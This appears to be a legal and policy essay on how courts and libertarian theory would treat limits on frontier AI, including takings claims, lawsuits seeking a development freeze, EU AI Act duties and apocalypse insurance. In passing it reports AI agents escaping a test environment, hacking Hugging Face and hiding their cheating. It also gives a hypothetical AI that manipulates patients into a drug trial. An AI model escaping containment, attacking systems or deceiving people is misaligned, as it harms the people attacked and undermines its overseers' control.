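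A data center is in much the same position as Mugler's brewery, because under a ban on the most advanced training runs, its owner could still use the chips for other work. A developer also could not claim a taking of a model it had only planned to train.

An existing model raises a harder question, because the company already owns it and made it lawfully. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) concerned a federal law that barred traders from selling artifacts containing eagle feathers, including those they had acquired before the ban. The Supreme Court held that losing the right to sell was not a taking, because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them.

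*Andrus* would protect a law that stopped Anthropic from selling access to a model but let its staff keep using it. It gives much less support to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would also forbid a developer to keep the weights, use the model internally, give the weights away or charge people to see what the model does.

*Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925) and *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020) would be better precedents for the government. Samuels had lawfully bought liquor for his own use before Georgia banned possession of it, and the Supreme Court let the state seize and destroy it without paying him. In *Maryland Shall Issue*, a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim from owners of devices that make rifles fire faster. Maryland had banned possession of the devices but had not taken them for itself or given them to anyone else.

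A developer's claim would therefore be strongest if the new department demanded a copy of the weights for its own use. That would look like the seizure of raisins in *Horne*, and the government would probably have to pay. The next strongest claim would come from a developer that offered to lock away the weights of a lawful, profitable model but had to erase them because of a single trait. If Congress let developers store existing weights securely during the pause, courts would probably treat the pause like a building moratorium and apply *Penn Central*. The sponsors' release requires the department to supervise the destruction of superintelligence but only the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, so the department might let a developer keep a modified version of a current model.

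Even a developer that won its case would receive the model's market value, not all the profit it had hoped to earn. The Court in *Andrus* was reluctant to count lost future profits because they are so uncertain, as are the profits from a model that a rival may surpass within months.

### Three requests to the courts

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). The alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar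 ban in September because it wanted "a more measured approach".

The nonprofit groups suing five AI developers rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a wrong that harms the health or comfort of a whole community. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the complaint cites executives' own warnings and incidents in which models escaped from tests and attacked government websites. Meta declined to comment on the day of the filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

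Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models and that safety policies should cover the whole industry rather than one company. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), so the pause gives the judge little reason to think the dispute is over.

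In October eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes a June 2023 class action that asked a federal court to freeze OpenAI's products temporarily and prevent them from surpassing human intelligence, but the suit did not produce such an order.

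### What the plaintiffs must prove

The nonprofits must first show that they have standing to sue. A private party can sue under California's unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. To sue for public nuisance, a private plaintiff must have suffered a different kind of injury from the general public. State attorneys general do not have to meet these requirements.

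The plaintiffs must then connect each company's conduct to a legal wrong. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The nonprofits can use executives' warnings to show similar knowledge. But lead paint had already poisoned children, while the worst harm alleged in the nonprofits' complaint has not happened.

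Courts sometimes stop a dangerous activity before it causes a disaster. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine and dig up the waste. No serious leak had occurred, but experts testified that the ground was sinking and that the chemicals could escape or explode. The majority required harm to be highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan argued in a separate opinion that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is very severe.

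Ryan's approach would help the nonprofits greatly, and it makes good sense for a harm that could kill millions. The majority's test, however, would probably defeat their broadest claim. CBS News reports that Amodei suggested in 2025 a 25 percent chance of disastrous outcomes from AI. That falls well short of "highly probable", and it describes AI development in general, whereas the Wilsonville experts had studied one site and could explain how its waste would escape.

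The evidence also differs between defendants. The OpenAI attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence against OpenAI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide their cheating. MeriTalk's list also includes three Anthropic incidents and one at Meta, but none at Google or SpaceX. A judge could not freeze Google's research on the grounds that OpenAI's tests were careless. Musk's remarks about the end of civilisation do not show how Google secures its models.

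Finally, a court order has to fit the wrong it remedies. If Florida proves that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge could order honest advertising and perhaps better age checks. Outside supervision of all new models is much harder to justify on that evidence. It is similarly hard for the eight states to justify a ban on self-improving AI with evidence of dangerous conversations about self-harm.

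### Defences against a court order

A court order is government action, so the Constitution limits it even when a private group requests it. An order blocking a model's release would face the same prior restraint objection as a release licence. An order blocking a training run would be easier to defend, though Anthropic or Google might repeat the argument xAI made in Colorado that building a model is expressive.

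Due process would help the companies less than it helps a developer facing a sudden agency decision, because a lawsuit gives them notice, evidence and a hearing. Their best due process argument is that the court's order would be too vague. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), the Supreme Court threw out a contempt finding because nobody could tell what the original order required. An order to "ensure" that a model has human values would be just as hard to obey, since people's values conflict and nobody can reliably test a model's values.

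A takings defence would probably fail, because a company that lost the nuisance case would fall under the nuisance exception in *Lucas*.

The companies may do better by asking the court to abstain than by raising constitutional objections. California judges can decline to decide an unfair competition claim if it would require them to set complex economic policy or do a regulator's job, and a request to freeze an industry gives them reason to decline. The nonprofits can respond that no regulator is doing that job.

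### Congress or a judge

| | Act of Congress | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | A reasonable belief, unless the law restricts speech | Proof against each defendant |
| Who must stop | Everyone in the country whom the law covers | The defendants |
| Most vulnerable feature | Unclear crimes, and the loss of existing models | An unclear command, or a restraint on speech |
| Who can lift it | Congress, or the department for the pause | The judge or an appeals court |

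A legislator who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe may reasonably vote for a pause, but a judge with the same belief should normally refuse to order one, because the plaintiffs have to prove their case and the defendants' rivals would remain free to continue. OpenAI's complaint about rules for only one company is self-serving, but this is a real weakness in Florida's request.

The nonprofits' suit reduces that problem by naming five companies as defendants. CBS News reports that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman voiced support in October for an industrywide slowdown. If that support was sincere, the defendants could settle by agreeing to the same limits in a court order that binds all five. By consenting, they would give up most constitutional objections, but companies outside the case could still develop AI without those limits.

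If the parties don't settle, a narrower order has a better chance than a freeze. A judge could forbid OpenAI from testing its agents' hacking abilities on any computer that can reach the internet. The Hugging Face attack directly supports such an order, and OpenAI's engineers would know exactly how to comply.

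## The EU AI Act and the freedom to conduct a business

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly protects the freedom to conduct a business, so an AI developer can challenge a regulation there on economic grounds directly. In the United States, it would have to recast the complaint as a claim about speech, property or procedure. The Charter has the same legal force as the EU's treaties, and American companies that sell models in Europe can generally rely on it too. However, the right has broad exceptions and has seldom defeated a regulation.

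### Three articles of the Charter

Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, but only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The freedom covers running a business, choosing whom to contract with and on what terms, and competing freely. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's page *Article 16* traces the right to court rulings from 1974 onwards. Eurac Research's *The 16th of all EU-r rights* points out that other human rights catalogues do not list it separately and usually treat it as part of the right to property.

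Article 17 protects everyone's right to "own, use, dispose of and bequeath" lawful possessions, and the state must pay fair compensation if it takes them. But the state may regulate how people use property as far as the general interest requires. The article does not protect mere commercial opportunities, so a developer could not claim the profits it hoped to earn from a future model.

Article 52 sets the conditions for limiting these rights:

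- a law must provide for the limit;
- the limit must leave the essence of the right intact;
- it must serve a public interest that the EU recognises, or protect other people's rights;
- it must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve its aim;
- it must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well;
- it must not impose burdens out of proportion to the aim.

Suitability, necessity and balance together make up the test of proportionality.

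### Football clips and council wages

In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld a severe limit on a broadcaster's business. Sky had bought the exclusive right to show Europa League football in Austria, and said it spent several million euros a year on the licence and production. The public broadcaster ORF had agreed to pay Sky €700 a minute for news clips. After Austria changed its law to follow an EU directive, Sky could charge only for the extra cost of giving ORF access to its satellite signal, which was zero.

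Sky's property claim failed because Sky signed its contract 20 months after the directive took effect, and so never acquired a right to charge more than the directive allowed. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about trade secrets in *Monsanto*. Both rulings would count against a developer that trained its model after the AI Act became law.

The Court of Justice accepted that the rule interfered with Sky's freedom to conduct a business, since Sky could no longer choose its customers or set its price. But the rule left the essence of that freedom intact, because Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell its rights. The rule aimed to keep the public informed, and giving broadcasters access to clips served that aim. A milder rule could have made ORF contribute to the cost of Sky's licence, but that might have deterred some broadcasters from asking for clips. The burden on Sky was also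 limited, because ORF could use no more than 90 seconds, only in general news programmes, and had to name the source.

German and Austrian courts had earlier considered free access to such clips disproportionate under their national constitutions. Judges can therefore apply much the same test to the same kind of rule and reach different results.

Six months later, the freedom to conduct a business prevailed in *Alemo-Herron*. A London council had privatised its leisure services, and the staff ended up working for a company, Parkwood. Their contracts tied their pay to agreements between public employers and unions. Parkwood could not take part in those negotiations and refused to pay increases agreed after it took over. FRA's *Alemo-Herron and Others v Parkwood Leisure Ltd* records that the Court of Justice held that a member state may not enforce such clauses against a new employer that cannot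 take part in the negotiations. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Court's view that Parkwood's contractual freedom was "seriously reduced".

The ruling is hard to defend. Parkwood could have paid less for a business that came with this obligation, and could later have tried to renegotiate with its staff. The ruling is also of limited help to AI developers, because the Court was restricting what Britain could add to an EU directive and did not strike down any EU law. A developer can't object merely that it had no say in a rule, since businesses have no say in most rules.

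### Amazon's online store

A closer precedent for the AI Act is the General Court's 2025 judgment in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*. The General Court hears most companies' challenges to EU decisions, and the Court of Justice hears appeals. Amazon was contesting the Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce risks to society, pay for an independent audit, publish a database of their advertisements and give researchers access to data.

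The court agreed that these duties interfered with Amazon's business, because they could be expensive and require complex technical changes. But it gave legislators wide discretion over complex economic and social choices, and said it would find a violation of Article 16 only if a measure was "manifestly inappropriate". Amazon argued that a shop does not create the kinds of risk the law describes. The judges pointed to Amazon's advertising rules, which ban political campaigning and pictures of children in danger, as a sign that such content could appear. Frontier developers would have the same difficulty arguing that their models don't create the risks a law describes, since many publish policies on how their models might help someone build a biological weapon.

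Amazon also did not estimate the cost of changing its computer systems, and the court said that even significant costs could be justified. The court rejected the property claim because administrative burdens do not deprive a company of its platform.

The General Court's judgment weakens the necessity step. In *Sky Österreich*, the Court of Justice said that legislators must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, but the General Court said that the existence of a milder alternative does not by itself prove a violation. This brings European review closer to the American rational-basis test, although the judges examined Amazon's alternatives and found that they would be less effective.

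Amazon has appealed the ruling, according to Tar's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has also appealed. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks the judges should not have let Amazon challenge some of the duties in that case.

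### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in America's FRONTIER Act. Providers of these models must:

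- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

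The duties on models have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the Commission can now demand information, gain access to models for testing, order changes and impose fines.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus kept those dates but postponed most rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators rushed the package through to replace the old deadline before it arrived on August 2, 2026. The package also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images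 of people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office asked some developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It also questioned more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed afterwards.

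### Are the duties proportionate?

Under the *Amazon* approach, a court would very probably uphold all four duties on systemic-risk models. The duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, but they do not affect the essence of that freedom, because a developer can still train and sell models. They also plainly serve public safety.

The necessity step differs from duty to duty. Incident reporting places little burden on developers, and officials have no milder way to learn about an event such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Security measures protect the developer's own property as well as the public. A developer might propose that the Commission trust its assurances instead of requiring evaluations, but this would work less well than testing if those assurances are unreliable. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the most demanding duties already depend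 on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The duty to reduce risk is the easiest to criticise, because the Act does not say how much risk may remain. A voluntary code of practice reduces this uncertainty by describing one way to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. Meta has not signed, but it must still obey the Act.

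The Act also lets a developer whose model meets the computing threshold present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. This weakens any complaint that the threshold covers harmless models. Amazon had asked for a similar chance to escape the user threshold in the Digital Services Act, and the General Court did not think the Charter required one.

The EU's Court of Justice also lets legislators act before a danger is certain. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), it upheld strict limits on a metallic fuel additive although scientists did not know how much harm it caused. Legislators must still rely on the best available evidence and may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. This principle suits AI regulation well, since much of the evidence about AI risks comes from tests of what a model could do.

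### Withdrawing a model

The Commission's most severe power is to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article does not set this condition for withdrawal, a harsher step, which need only meet the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate".

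In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the Court of Justice objected to a similarly vague power, which let Greek officials block mass dismissals after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the national economy. The Court accepted that a state may supervise mass dismissals, but held that Greece's criteria were too imprecise for employers to know when officials would use the power. Giubboni, in *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law*, criticises the Court's employment rulings for understanding business freedom in neoliberal terms. That criticism is compatible with requiring officials to announce their criteria.

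A court would probably uphold the withdrawal power by interpreting "necessary" strictly. The Commission would then have to explain why a filter or a restriction on the model's most dangerous abilities would not be enough. It could do so for a model that keeps breaking into other companies' computers and that its developer cannot control, but it would struggle to justify keeping a model like Fable off the market after its developer had fixed the reported weakness.

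A developer would also have better procedural protection than Anthropic, which had 90 minutes to comply with the June export order. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before requesting any measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage that gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before officials act, except in emergencies.

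A property claim against an order to withdraw a model would be weak, because the developer would keep the weights and could sell the model outside Europe. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the Court of Justice held that Britain did not have to compensate fish farmers even for stock that officials had ordered them to destroy to control disease. The farmers could still use their farms, much as a developer could still use its chips.

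### No Charter challenge so far

As of early December 2026, no developer was known to have used the Charter to challenge the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Companies can rarely sue directly to annul EU legislation, and the deadline for suing to annul the Act passed in 2024. They normally have to wait for a decision addressed to them, such as a fine, and then argue that the law behind it is invalid.

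Amazon used that route when the Commission designated its store as a very large platform. If the Commission wins its appeal on this point, an AI developer might be unable to challenge the safety duties when the Commission classifies its model as posing systemic risk. It would then have to wait until the Commission enforced a particular duty against it.

### Comparison with the United States

American courts protect speech much more strongly than business freedom, while European courts balance both against other interests, so each system reviews some rules more strictly than the other does.

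| Measure | American review | European review | Easier to uphold in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | Rational basis, unless training counts as speech | Proportionality, with wide discretion for legislators | The United States |
| A duty to publish test results and risk assessments | Free speech review, which is especially dangerous for forecasts | Proportionality, with protection for trade secrets | The EU |
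| A ban on releasing a dangerous model | Possibly a prior restraint | Proportionality, based on evidence about the model | The EU, unless American courts decide that release is not speech |

The AI Act does not cap compute; its compute threshold only triggers duties. If EU legislators adopted a cap, a developer could argue that testing finished models would work as well and would spare the harmless ones. A European judge would consider that argument, unlike an American judge applying rational-basis review, but might still uphold the cap under the *Amazon* standard. The explicit freedom to conduct a business therefore improves the developer's chances only a little.

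The difference is larger for disclosure duties. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule on climate-related financial risk reports, whereas the General Court upheld a law that requires platforms to analyse their effects on elections, public health and fundamental rights and to publish reports on what they find. The General Court also rejected Amazon's claim that the law violated freedom of expression, which Article 11 of the Charter protects.

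Article 11 would matter more if the Commission withdrew a chatbot that millions of people used to get information. A European court would still weigh users' interest against the danger, without starting from the strong American presumption against prior restraints. A dangerous model is therefore easier to stop in Europe than in the United States, but so is a model whose answers officials dislike, if judges do not examine the officials' evidence closely.

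A ban on releasing any new frontier model would be harder to defend in Europe than an order to withdraw a single model. A start-up with nothing else to sell could argue that the ban destroyed the essence of its freedom to conduct a business, and under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights no public benefit can justify doing so. OpenAI or Google could not easily make this argument, because they could keep selling the models they already have.

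## Compulsory insurance against AI catastrophe and libertarian rights

American and European courts ask whether a rule violates a developer's legal rights. Libertarians believe that people may do as they like with themselves and their property as long as they respect others' rights, so they must also ask whether the developer is violating the rights of others. If training a dangerous model violates those rights, a libertarian can consistently support stopping it. A proposal called apocalypse insurance relies on this reasoning. It would make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe they impose on others, and any developer that could not pay would have to stop.

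### The argument for making developers pay

The argument has six steps:

1. Everyone has a right not to suffer damage to their life or property without their consent.
2. Anyone who does such damage owes the victim compensation.
3. A person who risks doing more damage than he could ever pay for keeps the gains if all goes well, and leaves his victims with most of the loss if it does not.
4. Imposing such a risk is therefore a form of theft, and other people may insist that he either cover the risk, with his own money or with insurance, or stop.
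5. Frontier developers risk killing everyone, and nobody can compensate the dead.
6. Developers must therefore pay people now, at a price those people would accept for bearing the risk, or stop.

Ordinary insurance already lets people take risks that none of them could cover alone. Suppose that each of 100 companies is worth $1 billion and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. On average one disaster happens a year, so if every company pays $100 million a year into a shared fund, the fund can normally compensate the victims. (All the prices and probabilities in this section are invented unless a named author supplies them.)

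The argument for compulsory insurance does not depend on a government, because libertarians who want no state could enforce the requirement by refusing to trade with uninsured developers. It depends on the factual claim that frontier AI could kill everyone. It also depends on the moral claim, disputed among libertarians, that a person can wrong others merely by putting them at risk.

### Nozick on harm and compensation

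In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) tried to show that a minimal state, limited to protecting people's rights, could arise without violating anyone's. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) places the book in a dispute among American libertarians between supporters of such a state and anarchists led by the economist Murray Rothbard. To answer the anarchists, Nozick had to explain how anyone could rightly stop people who had not yet harmed anybody.

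Nozick imagines a boundary around each person, fixed by that person's rights. Someone who breaks your arm or takes your car without your consent has crossed it. He asks why anyone should forbid such acts instead of allowing them at a price, such as full compensation, a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened.

Nozick's most original answer appeals to fear. Suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 would fully make up for the injury, you would spend the month in dread. Other people who knew the law allowed this would be afraid too, and those he never injured would get nothing for their anxiety. You would not feel the same dread if he warned you that he might take your car on similar terms. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting acts that people would fear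 even if they were sure of compensation.

He also thinks that paying afterwards divides the gains unfairly. If a company would pay $500 for permission to do something to you, and you would accept $100, bargaining could produce any price in between. A rule that lets the company act first and pay you $100 later gives it the whole $400 gain. Some injuries may also be beyond compensation, and the person responsible may be unable to pay.

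But Nozick does not want to punish everyone who crosses a boundary without consent. People cause accidents despite good intentions, and they often cannot know in advance whom they will harm. Compensation afterwards may be enough when people do not fear the act and getting their consent beforehand would be impossible or very expensive. He admits that he has no exact rule for these cases.

An AI developer can't ask eight billion people for permission, which would normally count in favour of letting it act and compensate them afterwards. But people would fear a catastrophe that killed many of them, no payment could make up for it, and no company could afford the compensation. On Nozick's account, these are strong reasons to prohibit anything certain to cause such a catastrophe. It is harder to say what to do about a model that only might cause one.

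### Where to draw the line on risk

Nozick considers multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, and treating an act as a violation of rights when the result reaches a fixed threshold. But defenders of natural rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates a right. If the threshold is a penny, then imposing a one-in-100-million chance of destroying a $1 million house also violates a right, and hardly anyone could light a stove without violating someone's rights. Nozick finds no principled way to set the threshold.

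Society could prohibit a risky act, allow it if the person pays anyone he harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk. Apocalypse insurance is a version of the third option. Nozick considers that option fairer than paying only those harmed, but doubts that anyone could calculate and collect the payments at a reasonable cost.

Nozick also discusses a cheaper arrangement suggested by the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which people let one another impose ordinary risks of death. Drivers, for example, accept danger from other drivers in exchange for being allowed to endanger them. Nozick objects that a child killed by a car gets no comparable benefit. The arrangement suits frontier AI even less, because a few companies impose the risk on billions of people who cannot impose a similar risk in return.

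A rule against all uninsured risk could make ordinary life impossible. Nozick notes that an enormous number of actions slightly increase someone else's risk, and he thinks prohibiting all the uninsured ones would fit badly with a free society. He also asks why some people should bear the costs of other people's freedom. Apocalypse insurance partly avoids the problem, because small risks would be cheap to insure. A driver with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a stranger would owe $10 a year if a life were priced at $10 million.

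Other philosophers reject Nozick's treatment of risk or the larger theory around it. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution for risky but non-aggressive acts "radically mistaken". Warren argues that Nozick's attempt to justify the state fails, largely because he implicitly relies on a weaker idea of rights than his opponents hold. A libertarian who agrees with Warren will doubt that any state may regulate AI. That doubt does not give developers a right to endanger people, but it leaves open the question of who may stop them.

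### What a developer barred from training would be owed

A ban on a risky act also restricts people who would never have done harm. Nozick gives the example of a man with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without an accident. A driving ban seriously disadvantages him in a society that depends on cars, so the people it makes safer should compensate him. If taxis would cost him $6,000 a year and running a car would have cost $4,000, they would owe him $2,000 a year.

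Nozick calls this the principle of compensation, and he applies it narrowly. He denies that a factory's neighbours owe its owner anything when they stop him from using a profitable but dangerous process. The owner loses his best option but has other ways to make money, so the ban does not leave him worse placed than people normally are.

A frontier developer barred from training a larger model resembles the factory owner. It can still sell its existing models, train smaller ones or rent out its chips, so under Nozick's principle the public would owe it nothing for lost profits. Nozick suggests a possible exception for someone with no other way to earn a living, but engineers who can train frontier models can find other work. The takings clause might still require payment in some cases.

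Some users would have a better claim to compensation. Suppose a ban like the one Sanders and Casar proposed removed a model that a paralysed woman used to write letters and control her home. She would be at a serious disadvantage compared with other people, and those who gained safety from the ban ought to compensate her. They could give her a safer model instead of money, since Nozick allows compensation in kind.

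Under Nozick's principle, a state that forbids people to do ordinary but risky things without insurance must compensate those whom the ban would seriously disadvantage because they can't afford the premium. The cheapest way would almost certainly be to insure them at public expense. Nozick says he was surprised to reach this result from libertarian premises. The requirement would not cover frontier developers, because their risks are far from ordinary.

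### Rothbard's demand for an immediate threat

Rothbard would reject apocalypse insurance. In Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, an excerpt from *The Ethics of Liberty*, he allows force only against an actual invasion of someone's person or property or against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". Anyone who uses force in defence must prove that the aggression has begun.

Rothbard fears that governments can use vague future dangers to excuse any kind of tyranny. Supporters of Prohibition argued that drinking made crime more likely. He writes that, by the same reasoning, a government could force everyone to take vitamins, because people who lack them become irritable and might commit crimes.

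By this standard, a training run in a data center is not aggression. But OpenAI's agents invaded someone's property when they broke into Hugging Face, so the site could defend itself and demand damages. Rothbard would probably not blame a developer whose model explained how to make a weapon. He holds that a speaker who urges a mob to burn and loot is not responsible for what its members choose to do, unless the speaker was part of a criminal plan. He also rules out force against people who only reduce someone's income, so workers who lost their jobs to AI would have no claim.

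Rothbard's rule makes it harder for officials to invent a pretext, but it works badly when nobody can stop a danger once it becomes immediate. Suppose a hobbyist breeds smallpox in his garage out of curiosity. He threatens nobody, and any leak would be an accident. Under Rothbard's rule, the neighbours would apparently have to wait for the leak, when it would be too late to defend themselves.

Nozick has a better way to separate such cases. He asks whether the harm depends on a further decision to do wrong. He thinks a country may not attack a neighbour merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might become hostile. But it may attack if the neighbour has begun a countdown to using a device that might conquer it, even if the probability of harm is the same, because the harm no longer depends on a new decision. The test also explains what was wrong with the argument for Prohibition,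 since a drinker commits robbery only if he decides to, while smallpox can escape without any such decision.

The test gives a stronger reason to stop an AI model that may escape its developer's control than one that terrorists may misuse, because a weapons recipe hurts nobody until someone chooses to follow it. Nozick notices that his principle, as first stated, would even protect someone who published the plans of banks' alarm systems, and he doesn't resolve how far to accept that.

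The test also makes a cap on training harder to justify than a ban on release, because a developer could train a model and keep it contained. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it.

### Pricing a catastrophe

If developers must pay for the risk, the simplest premium is the yearly chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss. The table gives this premium for a $10 trillion disaster and for the death of all eight billion people, with each life valued at $1 million.

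| Yearly chance | Premium for a $10 trillion loss | Premium for everyone's death |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 million | $8 billion |
| One in a thousand | $10 billion | $8 trillion |
| One in a hundred | $100 billion | $80 trillion |

A large developer could easily pay $10 million a year in premiums, but very few companies could pay $100 billion. If a developer can spend at most $50 billion a year on cover for a $10 trillion loss, it would have to close once the yearly risk of that loss passed 0.5%. Above that point the insurance requirement works as a ban, though the developer can end the ban by making its work safer. This is an advantage over a fixed limit on training compute, which stays the same however safe the work is.

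The premium depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate reliably. If one expert put the yearly risk at 0.1 percent and another at 1 percent, a developer could afford the premium under the first estimate but would have to close under the second. Car insurers can check their estimates against millions of past accidents, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Whoever chose the estimate would therefore have the kind of discretion over a company that Hayek distrusted.

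Sharing the risk wouldn't work either. The fund for 100 companies works because it collects enough each year to pay for a typical disaster. An insurer that charged $10 million a year against a $10 trillion loss would need a million years of premiums to pay one claim. Its promise to pay would be worthless unless a government guaranteed it.

An insurer could sell cover against human extinction for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to claim, and the policy would give the developer no reason to be careful. Apocalypse insurance would therefore make developers pay the people at risk in advance, which is closer to buying their permission than to insurance.

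Buying everyone's permission to impose the risk would be expensive. A $100 billion premium shared equally among eight billion people comes to $12.50 each, and few people would accept that for a 1 percent chance of dying within the year. If a life is valued at $1 million, each person would receive $10,000, for a total of $80 trillion, which is more than half of what the world produces in a year.

Some people would refuse even $10,000, and a billionaire might refuse any amount. If everyone must agree, one refusal stops the project. If an agency sets a price for everybody, the developer is no longer buying consent, and Nozick's objection to crossing people's boundaries at a price they never negotiated applies again. The developer could offer a share of the wealth its models may create instead of cash, but it would pay nothing today, and the share would be worthless if the models killed everyone.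 The developer also could not pay people who have not been born.

These difficulties do not show that developers may impose the risk for free. If a risk is so large that no company could pay a fair price for imposing it, that is a reason to forbid it. But a legislature that reached this conclusion would do better to pass an explicit ban, which voters could debate, than to set a premium that nobody could pay.

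### Punitive damages for near misses

Lawsuits over smaller accidents avoid some of these problems, because the victims are alive and the developer can usually pay. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that ordinary negligence law would hold AI developers responsible too rarely. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he should have been driving such a large car. Similarly, a developer that took the usual precautions would escape liability, even if they were inadequate.

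Weil would therefore apply strict liability to frontier AI, as the law does to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under strict liability, the person responsible pays for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Weil accepts that this rule still has the weakness Ball pointed out, which is that it can't deter a company from causing more damage than it could pay for.

Weil proposes covering that gap with punitive damages, an extra sum on top of compensation, when a small accident reveals that a developer was risking a much larger one. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to achieve its goal, and a more capable system might have behaved well until it could do something far worse. The court would make the developer pay for that larger risk as well as for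 the patients' injuries.

The method depends on how often near misses occur, and they would be rarer if a model hid its intentions. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, courts could cover the whole loss by adding $10 billion to each judgment, which a large developer might be able to pay. If there were only ten, each judgment would need an extra $1 trillion, more than the $800 billion company in Ball's example was worth. Weil accepts this limit and says that governments may need to consider requiring approval before release if near misses are rare.

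Nozick's theory gives some support to compulsory insurance. Someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's head has imposed a risk even if the gun does not fire. An excerpt from Rothbard in Mises Daily points the other way. Rothbard thinks an offender loses his rights only to the extent that he has taken away someone else's, so a developer would not lose any rights over a catastrophe that has not happened.

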